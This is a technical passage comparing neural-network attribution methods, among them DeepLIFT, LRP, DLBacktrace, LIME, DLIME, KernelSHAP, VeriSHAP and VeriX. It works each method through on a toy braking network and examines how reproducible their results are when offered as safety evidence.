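Integrated gradients needs a separate gradient calculation for every point on the line. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a reference in a single backward pass. It first runs the network on both and records the difference Δ in each unit's value between the two runs. Each input xi then contributes wi·Δxi to the change in a weighted sum. The bias cancels because it is the same in both runs.

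For a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, the rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its weighted sum. The result, called a multiplier, is the average slope of the function between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT combines multipliers the way the chain rule combines gradients, by multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the products.

For the toy system at (2, 1) with reference (0, 0):

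1. The sum of the first unit goes from −1 to 2, a change of 3. Its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3.
2. The sum and the output of the second unit both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1.
3. The multiplier of x1 is 2 · 2/3 · 1 + 1 · 1 · 1 = 7/3, and that of x2 is 2 · 2/3 · 1 + 1 · 1 · (−1) = 1/3.
4. The changes in x1 and x2 are 2 and 1, so the contributions are 14/3 and 1/3.

Integrated gradients gives the same answer. The two methods always match in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, because each weighted sum changes at a steady rate along the straight line. In deeper networks they can differ. For the braking force b, which adds another ReLU, the rescale rule gives (2.8, 0.2) and integrated gradients gives (2.95, 0.05). Both pairs add up to 3, but DeepLIFT gives x2 four times as much credit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding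 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple models. The approximation failed on recurrent networks that multiply unit outputs together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), which give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Rearranging a network's layers can therefore change the attributions used as safety evidence, even if every output stays the same.

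The rescale rule can also miss a feature. If a network computes the smaller of two inputs as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. Integrated gradients does the same. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative changes arriving at a unit. It measures the effect of each change on its own and after the other, then averages the two results. This approximates Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of sharing credit, and splits the credit equally between x1 and x2 in this example. For the toy system, RevealCancel gives 25/6 and 5/6, so x2 gets two and a half times as much as under the rescale rule.

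The best choice of rule varied between experiments. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the picture, to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. RevealCancel was best at identifying which pixels to erase, and using the rescale rule in some layers made the results worse. On simulated DNA, using RevealCancel in every layer produced more noise than using the rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the rest. But the rescale rule alone, like integrated gradients, sometimes missed one of two patterns that the network was supposed to detect together.

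### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit distributes the relevance it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) gives a general rule that covers several variants:

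Rj = Σk [aj · ρ(wjk) / (ε + Σ0,j aj · ρ(wjk))] · Rk

Here aj is the output of unit j, wjk is the weight from j to a unit k in the next layer, and Rk is the relevance of k. The 0 under the second sum stands for the bias, which counts as one more unit with a constant output of 1. In the basic version, LRP-0, ρ leaves the weights unchanged and ε is zero.

For the toy system at (2, 1):

1. The output starts with a relevance of 5. The first unit contributed 2 · 2 = 4 to the score and the second contributed 1, so they receive 4 and 1.
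2. The sum of the first unit is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Of its relevance of 4, x1 gets 2/2 · 4 = 4, x2 gets 1/2 · 4 = 2 and the bias gets −1/2 · 4 = −2.
3. The sum of the second unit is 2 − 1 = 1. Of its relevance of 1, x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1.
4. In total, x1 gets 6, x2 gets 1 and the bias gets −2.

The relevance still adds up to 5 at every stage, a property called conservation, but only if the bias is included. The inputs alone add up to 7, as they did with gradient times input, because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues proved this, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result differently. Unlike gradient times input, LRP-0 also shows how much relevance went to the bias. Both methods handle saturation poorly. For the braking force b, LRP-0 assigns (0, 0) to the sensors and the entire force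 of 3 to a bias.

A weighted sum close to zero makes the shares in LRP-0 extremely large. LRP-ε moves the denominator away from zero by adding a small ε when the sum is positive and subtracting it when the sum is negative. Some relevance then disappears, and a larger ε removes more. With ε = 0.001, the value used in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the contributions in the toy example change by less than 0.01.

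The LRP-γ variant adds γ times the positive weights to the original weights, which gives positive contributions a larger share. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a γ above zero as a way to make explanations more robust. With γ = 1, the positive weights in the toy system double. The first unit divides its relevance of 4 in the proportions 4 : 2 : −1, which gives 3.2 to x1, 1.6 to x2 and −0.8 to the bias. The second unit divides its relevance of 1 in the proportions 4 : −1, which gives 4/3 to x1 and −1/3 to x2. The totals are about 4.53 for x1, 1.27 for x2 and −0.80 for the bias. As γ grows, the bias share shrinks towards zero, and the totals for x1 and x2 approach about 3.67 and 1.33.

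Another version, also called LRP, leaves the bias out of the denominator. It divides the first unit's relevance of 4 between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2:1, so this small change in the formula moves the totals from (6, 1) to (14/3, 1/3). The new totals match those from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT here because both hidden units are at zero at the baseline.

This ambiguity explains some contradictory statements about the method. Sarpong and Commey omit the bias from the basic rule and say that LRP-ε equals gradient times input only in networks without biases. Ancona and colleagues include the bias and don't need this restriction. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives different answers for their two equivalent networks. It gives (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) when the bias is left out, but (3, −1) for both networks when the bias is included, so basic LRP with the bias does not violate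 implementation invariance in this example.

LRP also depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid or softplus units. These units output a non-zero value when their weighted sum is zero, so dividing the output by a sum near zero can produce a very large number that concentrates the relevance on a few features.

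### DLBacktrace

Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2025), in *DLBacktrace*, present a related method as deterministic and independent of baselines, auxiliary models and external data. They work for the company AryaXAI, which develops the method and publishes it as open-source software. They call it model-agnostic, but it needs access to the weights. The term here means that the method works with many kinds of architecture. It proceeds as follows:

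1. The software builds a graph from the architecture and weights, with the output as the root and the inputs as the leaves.
2. It places a starting amount of relevance at the root and passes it back breadth-first, finishing each level before going to the next.
3. It stops when every input has received its relevance.

At each unit, the software adds up the positive contributions Xp, the negative contributions Xn and the bias b to get a total T. It assigns them the fractions Xp/T, Xn/T and b/T of the unit's relevance, then divides each part among the inputs that produced it. It also blocks some contributions when an activation function is saturated. A second mode, called contrastive, keeps separate positive and negative scores for every unit.

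With a starting relevance of 5, these fractions assign (6, 1) to the toy system's inputs and −2 to the bias, as in LRP-0. But the printed formula for negative contributions has an extra minus sign. Taken literally, it changes the −1 that x2 receives from the second unit to +1, so the inputs get (6, 3) and the total, including the bias, is 7 instead of 5. The sign may be a misprint, but an assessor who programmed the method from the paper would get a different explanation from one who used a correct version.

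*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that uses the graph that libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow already construct to compute gradients, instead of building one specifically for LRP. In networks with connections that skip layers, the order of the steps matters because a unit must receive relevance from all the units it feeds before passing any on.

Sankarapu and colleagues point out that DLBacktrace's relevance scores do not change when the calculation is repeated. This distinguishes it from LIME and sampled versions of SHAP, but LRP, DeepLIFT, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline are equally repeatable.

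The claim that DLBacktrace needs no baseline is also doubtful, because an input of zero always receives zero relevance, which makes zero a hidden baseline. Suppose engineers recalibrate the second toy sensor to report u = x2 − 1 and adjust the biases so that the system brakes exactly as before. At the physical reading where x2 was 1, u is 0, and the sensor's relevance falls from 1 to 0 under both LRP-0 and DLBacktrace. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the engineers convert the baseline too, a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls affine scale invariance.

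Sankarapu and colleagues compared DLBacktrace with other methods on three kinds of data:

| Data and network | Measure | DLBacktrace | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 loan records, four-layer network | MPRT (lower is better) | 0.562 | SHAP 0.684, LIME 0.933 |
| 1,024 loan records, four-layer network | Complexity (lower is better) | 2.201 | SHAP 1.234, LIME 2.57 |
| 500 small photographs, ResNet-34 | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.199 | 0.009 to 0.018 |
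| 500 small photographs, ResNet-34 | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.249 to 0.253 |
| Film reviews, BERT | Difference between removal orders (higher is better) | 15.3 | Integrated gradients 53.5, random order 0.6 |

On the photographs, DLBacktrace had a faithfulness correlation of 0.199, while Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and integrated gradients scored close to zero. Faithfulness correlation compares the importance assigned to features with the change in the output when they are altered. A perfect score is 1, so even DLBacktrace's result is weak. The low scores may reflect the test as much as the methods.

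On the photographs, DLBacktrace scored 0.617 for maximum sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation after a slight change in the input, while the other methods scored between 154 and 1,070. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the measure grows with the size of the attribution numbers and can favour a method simply because its attributions are small. The other methods also gave infinite values on some batches, and Sankarapu and colleagues left those values out of the averages.

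The text experiment removed words in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured how differently the network reacted. Integrated gradients performed best by a wide margin, and DLBacktrace also ranked below SmoothGrad and attention rollout, a method based on the network's attention weights. None of the three comparisons included LRP or DeepLIFT, the methods that DLBacktrace most resembles, so the results do not show whether it improves on them. A developer of DLBacktrace carried out the tests.

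### Are the rules only conventions?

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. For the toy system, (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) both add up to 5, and so do infinitely many other pairs. Every method needs other rules to choose among them, and critics can object that these rules are conventions rather than discoveries about the network.

Integrated gradients has the strongest defence, since its axioms exclude most alternatives and it depends only on the function that the network computes. But its straight-line path is still a choice. In the toy example, the contributions are (4, 1) if x1 moves from 0 to 2 before x2 moves from 0 to 1, and (5, 0) in the opposite order. Requiring equal treatment of interchangeable features rules out both orders, but averaging over all orders also satisfies the axioms. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients gives all the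 credit to the smaller input, while this average divides it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

The main argument for DeepLIFT is that it handles saturation in a single backward pass, while integrated gradients may need hundreds of gradient calculations. But Shrikumar and colleagues chose between its two rules according to which worked better on each task. LRP is equally fast, keeps track of the biases, and lets engineers use different rules in different layers. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that such mixtures reflect a network's behaviour better than any single rule. Yet *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes the rules as heuristic, and being able to combine them gives a developer more ways to obtain a convenient result.

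A method based on conventions can still reveal a real fault. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical contributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to inspect the architecture, and they confirmed that a flaw had kept it from combining information about atoms with information about their neighbours.

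### What an assessor needs to see recorded

The toy system shows how much information a record must contain. All of these results are for the same weights and the same input, (2, 1), and every method that needs a baseline uses (0, 0):

| Method and settings | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | not reported |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 4.67 | 0.33 | none |
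| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.53 | 1.27 | −0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 4.67 | 0.33 | none |
| Integrated gradients, 5 end points | 5.2 | 0.6 | none |
| Integrated gradients, 5 midpoints | 4.4 | 0.2 | none |
| DeepLIFT, rescale | 4.67 | 0.33 | none |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 4.17 | 0.83 | none |

Every row ranks x1 above x2, so an assessor who only wanted to know which sensor mattered more would get the same answer from each. But the contribution of x2 ranges from 0.2 to 1.27, so a safety argument that relied on its size would depend on the settings.

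Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution of this kind. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The first seven describe the calculation:

1. The model and the exact output to explain, such as a class score before or after the softmax.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the heat map.
3. The baseline, or the set of baselines.
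4. What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters the input.
5. The path and the number of steps, or the way of sampling combinations of features.
6. The axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not.
7. The approximation error, and the seeds of any random steps.

The last three items cover the quality of the evidence. They are a check that the explanation depends on what the network has learned, measurements of faithfulness and stability, and a list of the known weaknesses that apply. As an example, Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an image classifier that they explain with integrated gradients. They list a score before the softmax, individual pixels as features, a baseline blurred with a radius setting of 30 pixels, a straight path with 200 steps, and an error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps.

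An assessor would need more information to recompute that explanation. The number of steps does not determine where the points lie, and their placement changed the contribution of x2 in the toy system by a factor of three. The first item covers the architecture and the training data, but these do not determine the weights, so the record should identify the exact weights file. Sarpong and Commey count the rule for passing relevance backwards among the basic choices behind an attribution, but do not name it in any of their ten items. For LRP, the record has to give the rule for every layer, the values of ε and γ, and how the biases are treated. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* adds two settings: a special rule for the input layer, and whether the software merges normalisation layers with their neighbours before starting.

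The record should also include the software version, because a program may differ from the printed formula, as the minus sign in the DLBacktrace paper illustrates. The developer and the assessor should also agree on these settings before anyone computes an explanation, because a complete record lets the assessor reproduce a heat map but does not show how many other baselines or rules the developer tried first.

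## Surrogate models and Shapley values without random sampling

Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP require access to a network's weights. An outside assessor may only be able to feed inputs into a supplier's network and read the outputs. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, work under this restriction. LIME fits a simple surrogate model that imitates the network around one input, and SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the output when features are switched on in different orders. Both normally rely on random sampling, and researchers have tried several ways of removing it.

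### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies. Each copy keeps a random selection of superpixels and replaces the others with a baseline value such as grey. A mask of ones and zeros records which superpixels remain.
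3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²). The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, giving more importance to copies with more weight. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For tables of data, LIME draws the altered copies from a normal distribution fitted to the training data.

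The results vary between runs because the second step selects copies at random. The toy braking system at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), has only four possible copies: f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(2, 1) = 5. If a run misses (0, 1), a linear model fits the other three outputs exactly, with coefficients (4, 1). If it misses (2, 0), the coefficients are (5, 0). A run with four draws has only a 9 percent chance of including all four copies.

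Drawing more samples reduces this variation, but *S-LIME* (2021) notes that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. More samples also take longer, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that LIME spends most of its running time querying the network. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier.

### Why LIME needs so many samples

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the weights are a main cause of LIME's sensitivity to this noise. With 20 superpixels and the default kernel width for images, 0.25, a copy missing one superpixel has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most random copies are missing about half. Only about 2 in 100,000 are missing at most one, so 5,000 draws would include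 such a copy only about one time in ten.

LIME also applies a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. When the weights are this small, the penalty outweighs the data. In the toy system, using each of the four copies once with a width of 0.25 and the default penalty of 1 gives two coefficients below 0.000001, although the sensors change the output by 5. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) argues that LIME does not need the penalty. Ridge regression is meant for noisy data, and LIME's data have no noise because they are the model's own outputs.

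Tan and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At the default width, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two variants, GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, gave repeatable results with 200 to 400 samples. GLIME-Binomial draws nearby copies more often instead of giving them more weight, and GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the input instead of removing superpixels.

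GLIME-Binomial's result at the default width (σ = 0.25) is less impressive than it looks. The method keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which at this width is within about one ten-millionth of 1. Nearly all of its 400 copies would be the original image, and a ridge regression on identical images gives every superpixel the same coefficient, so the explanation would be perfectly repeatable without showing which superpixels matter. The comparison at larger widths is more useful, and GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples there too.

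Tan and colleagues also proved how many samples are enough to reach a given accuracy. This number grows with 2^(8d) for LIME but only with d⁵ for GLIME-Binomial. Both are upper bounds, so LIME may need fewer samples than its bound suggests.

A wider kernel gives more copies a meaningful weight, which makes LIME more repeatable. But Visani and colleagues found that it also makes the linear model fit the network less closely. Their method, OptiLIME, searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen quality of fit.

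### Fixing the seed

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) gives two ways to make LIME consistent, fixing the random seed or choosing the samples with a deterministic algorithm. Fixing the seed is easier, but the result still depends on which seed is used. In the toy system, one seed could always give (4, 1) and another (5, 0). An assessor would learn more from runs with many different seeds, because the spread of the results shows how precise each coefficient is.

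When there are few features, LIME does not have to sample. Ten features have 1,024 possible masks, fewer than the 5,000 samples that the standard software draws, so a program could use each mask once. For the toy system without a penalty, this gives (4.5, 0.5) if all four copies have equal weight and (4.67, 0.67) if the weight halves with each missing sensor. The calculation is deterministic, but the result still depends on the kernel width.

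### DLIME

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, replaced the random copies with real training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat every training record as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree.
2. Cut the tree where the gap between successive merges is largest. For datasets with two classes, this gave two clusters.
3. Find the training record nearest to the input and select its cluster.
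4. Fit a linear regression to the model's predictions for the records in that cluster. The coefficients are the explanation.

Zafar and Khan tested DLIME on data about breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis. For each dataset they trained a random forest and a small neural network, and explained the same input ten times. They measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the sets of features selected in different runs. DLIME's distance was 0 in every case. LIME's average distance was 9 to 18 percent for the random forests and 39 to 58 percent for the neural networks.

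The algorithm printed in the 2019 paper would also score 0, even though it ignores the network. Its last step fits the regression to the records' distances from the input, not to the model's predictions, so it would give the same explanation for every network. The paper's text describes the method correctly.

Zafar and Khan (2021), in *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, also tested faithfulness, on six real and six synthetic datasets. They added a version called DLIME-Tree, which fits ten decision trees instead of a linear regression. The scores below measure how closely the direction of an explanation matches a reference, with 1 as a perfect match:

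| Dataset | DLIME | DLIME-Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.512 |
| Liver disease | 0.649 | 0.407 | 0.462 |
| Hepatitis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Thyroid | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| Cardiography | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.209 |
| Synthetic III | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.998 |

DLIME scored higher than LIME on seven of the twelve datasets, the same on two and lower on three. The scores measured agreement with a separate logistic regression trained on the same data, not with the network or random forest being explained. A faithful explanation of the network could therefore score badly if the network had learned something that a logistic regression cannot express. The test also gives little support for the clustering step, because using the 50 nearest training records scored the same as DLIME on the breast cancer and liver data.

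DLIME's explanations are repeatable, but they depend on the training data as well as the network. Suppose the training record nearest to (2, 1) in the toy system is (1.5, 1.6), and the rest of its cluster is (1, 1.5) and (1.2, 1.9). In all three records x1 is smaller than x2, so they lie in the linear region where f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2. DLIME returns (2, 2), which suggests that the sensors matter equally, but the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 1). Adding a closer training record from a cluster in the same linear region as (2, 1) would change DLIME's result to (3, 1), even if the network stayed the same.

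Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate a model badly where there are few training records. These regions are important in safety work because investigators often need to explain unusual inputs. DLIME is also hardly a local method when its clusters are large, because the input affects the linear regression only by determining which cluster is used. With two clusters, DLIME can give only two sets of coefficients.

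### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. We start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

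φi = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain feature i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values, and the first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i.

For the toy system at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x1 contributes 4 and x2 contributes 1 if x1 comes first. If x2 comes first, x1 contributes 5 and x2 contributes 0. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 4.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

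Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used earlier game theory results to show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must be complete, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

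Integrated gradients is also complete, but gives (4.67, 0.33) for the same network, input and baseline. A formula in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) helps explain the difference. Let z1 and z2 be 0 when a sensor is at its baseline and 1 when it has its actual value. Shapley values depend only on the toy system's outputs at the four combinations of z1 and z2, and the function 4·z1 + z1·z2 matches all four. Averaging this function's gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the Shapley values, 4.5 and 0.5. Integrated gradients follows the same line but averages the gradient of the network itself, so its result depends on where along the line each ReLU switches on.

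This can be a weakness, because some of the combinations may be unrealistic. If both toy sensors measured the distance to the same obstacle, a reading of 2 from one and 0 from the other might never occur in normal use, but the Shapley values would still depend on the network's output for that combination.

### Sampling in KernelSHAP

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, because each existing set can include the new feature or not. Two features have 4 sets, 20 have about a million, and 64 have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Some models, including decision trees, have a structure that allows much faster exact calculation. For neural networks in general, no efficient method is known, and exact calculation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves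 that exact calculation is intractable for networks with sigmoid units, even with a single fixed baseline.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a regression like LIME's, but without a penalty. It weights a set of s features out of M by (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. It also requires the contributions to be complete, so in the toy system they must add up to 5. The sensors give outputs of 4 and 0 on their own, and the regression divides the remaining 1 equally between them, which gives the exact Shapley values of 4.5 and 0.5.

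KernelSHAP is exact when it uses every possible set of features. With many features, it samples sets at random, and those with more weight are more likely to be drawn, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes. Users often add a second source of randomness by replacing the single baseline with a random sample of training records, called the background, and averaging over it. In the toy system, the background record (0, 0) gives Shapley values of (4.5, 0.5), while (2, 2) gives (0, −1). Averaging over both gives (2.25, −0.25), so the sign of the Shapley value for x2 depends on which records are sampled.

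*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this randomness with backgrounds of 100 records. In one example, a neural network rejected a loan application with high confidence. The top three features in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run with the same method and network, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

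On the two largest datasets, changing the background data generally altered the explanations more than retraining the model did. These datasets had only 8 and 10 features, so KernelSHAP could use every set of features, and the remaining variation came from the background data. When there were too many features for this, the seed that should have controlled the choice of sets had no effect. A developer who fixes a seed should therefore run the software again to check that the explanation repeats.

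Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the training data by the centres of a few clusters. This made the explanations more repeatable, but they could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. As with DLIME, the clusters reduced the variation partly by changing what the explanations measured.

### Exact values and proven bounds

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, developed VeriSHAP, which can compute exact Shapley values without trying every set. It uses bound propagation, a verification technique that passes a range of inputs through a network and returns limits that the output cannot exceed. The algorithm has four steps:

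1. Put all feature sets into one group.
2. Use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the output for every set in the group.
3. Combine these limits, using the Shapley weights, into a lower and an upper bound on each feature's value.
4. Split the group into sets that include a certain feature and sets that do not. Repeat this for the groups that cause the most uncertainty, until the bounds are close enough or meet.

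For x1 in the toy system, the contribution is 4 without x2 and 5 with it, so the tightest bounds before any split are 4 and 5. Splitting on x2 separates the two cases, and weighting each by one half gives a Shapley value of exactly 4.5. In larger networks, the method saves time when the output is the same for many sets, because it can treat them as one group.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a program that tries every set. The table shows median times for ten inputs per dataset, with a 600-second limit. A dash means the program reached that limit or ran out of memory.

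| Dataset | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Auto (25 features) | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Sonar (60 features) | – | 13 s | – |

ExactSHAP was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features in these tables. It took 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 superpixels, because the output was constant over many sets. But it failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the running time does not depend on the number of features alone. It also depends on the type of network. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU units and 670 seconds with tanh units, which are smooth.

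"Within 10%" means that the true value is at most 10 percent of the network's output away from the middle of the bounds. For the toy output of 5, this would allow bounds of 0 and 1 for x2, so its ranking against other small contributions could be uncertain. But the bounds are proven, whereas a single run of KernelSHAP doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its spread, with the largest samples that fitted in memory, took 346 seconds on the mushroom data and 351 seconds on Auto, longer than VeriSHAP took to find the exact answer in each case.

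*TN-SHAP-G* instead fits a surrogate whose Shapley values are easy to compute. The surrogate is multilinear, meaning no variable is raised to a power above one, as in 4·z1 + z1·z2. With n features, its gradient along the diagonal is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n points on the diagonal are enough to calculate its average exactly. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the surrogate, but they are correct for the network only if the surrogate matches it on every set of features. A developer who submits them as evidence would also need to show how well the surrogate fits the network.

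## Feature sets proved sufficient for a prediction

Verification can also prove that some of the input features were enough for a prediction. This kind of explanation needs no baseline. Suppose each sensor in the toy braking system can read anything from 0 to 2. If we hold x1 at 2, then h1 = 1 + x2 and h2 = 2 − x2, so f = 4 + x2. This is at least 4, so the system brakes whatever x2 is, and {x1} is a sufficient feature set. If we hold only x2 at 1, x1 can drop to 0, where f = 0 and the system does not brake, so {x2} is not sufficient.

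The general definition starts from a range Ω of inputs around x. A set A of features is sufficient if every input in Ω that agrees with x on A gets the same prediction:

for all x′ in Ω: (x′i = xi for every i in A) ⟹ prediction(x′) = prediction(x)

Such a set is also called an abductive explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing to vary, so a useful set must also be small. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if we remove any one feature, from minimum sets, which have the fewest features of any sufficient set. In the paper's example, the second and third features form a minimal set, because neither is sufficient without the other. The pair is not a minimum set, because the first feature is sufficient alone.

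### Sets for small changes

If the free pixels of an image could take any value, they could form a completely different picture. Most methods for image networks therefore let each free feature change by at most a chosen amount, ε. For the toy system at (2, 1), ε = 0.6 lets x1 range from 1.4 to its maximum of 2, and x2 from 0.4 to 1.6:

| Sensor held fixed | Lowest possible f | Does the system always brake? |
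|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6 | no |
| x1 | 4.4 | yes |
| x2 | 3.2 | yes |

Within this smaller range, {x2} is also sufficient, and both one-sensor sets are minimal. If ε is below 0.5, f stays above 3 even when both sensors vary, so the empty set is sufficient. The explanation is then empty, and a larger ε is needed to learn anything about the individual sensors.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) defines an optimal robust explanation as a set A of features with two properties. First, changing the features outside A by up to ε changes the output by at most a tolerance δ. Second, if any one feature of A is also allowed to change, the output can change by more than δ. For classification δ is 0, so the label must stay the same. For a network that estimates a quantity, the user chooses δ. "Optimal" here means minimal, in that no feature can be removed from A, but a different set with fewer features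 may exist.

### VeriX

The tool that Wu and colleagues built, VeriX, finds such a set with the help of a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample:

1. Replace each feature in turn, for example with zero, and measure how much the network's score falls. Rank the features from least to most sensitive.
2. Take the next feature in this order. Let it vary by up to ε together with all the features freed so far, and hold the rest fixed.
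3. Ask the verifier whether any input in this range changes the prediction.
4. If none does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, add it to the explanation and store the verifier's counterexample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature is either free or in the explanation.

One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that failed the test once would fail it again. Freeing more features later only adds ways to change the prediction.

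In the toy system, setting x1 to zero lowers f by 5 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1, so VeriX tests x2 first. With ε = 0.6, the verifier proves that x2 can vary without changing the decision. When x1 varies as well, the verifier finds the input (1.4, 0.4), where f is 2.6 and the system does not brake. VeriX therefore returns {x1} as the explanation and stores (1.4, 0.4) as the counterexample. If it had tested x1 first, it would have let x1 vary and returned {x2}.

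Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits and on the ten most common classes in a set of German traffic signs. Both networks had only 20 ReLU units. The table shows averages per image:

| Images | Pixels | ε | Set size, sensitivity order | Set size, random order | Time, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 5% | 181 | 294 | 175 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 0.5% | 357 | 384 | 854 s |

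The guarantee for the traffic signs is narrow, since 0.5 percent is little more than one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

The sets for the digits included many black background pixels. To recognise a 2, the network also has to rule out strokes that would make it a 0 or a 3, so the absence of white in certain places is part of the reason for the prediction. Someone judging the explanation by its plausibility might have marked these pixels as a mistake.

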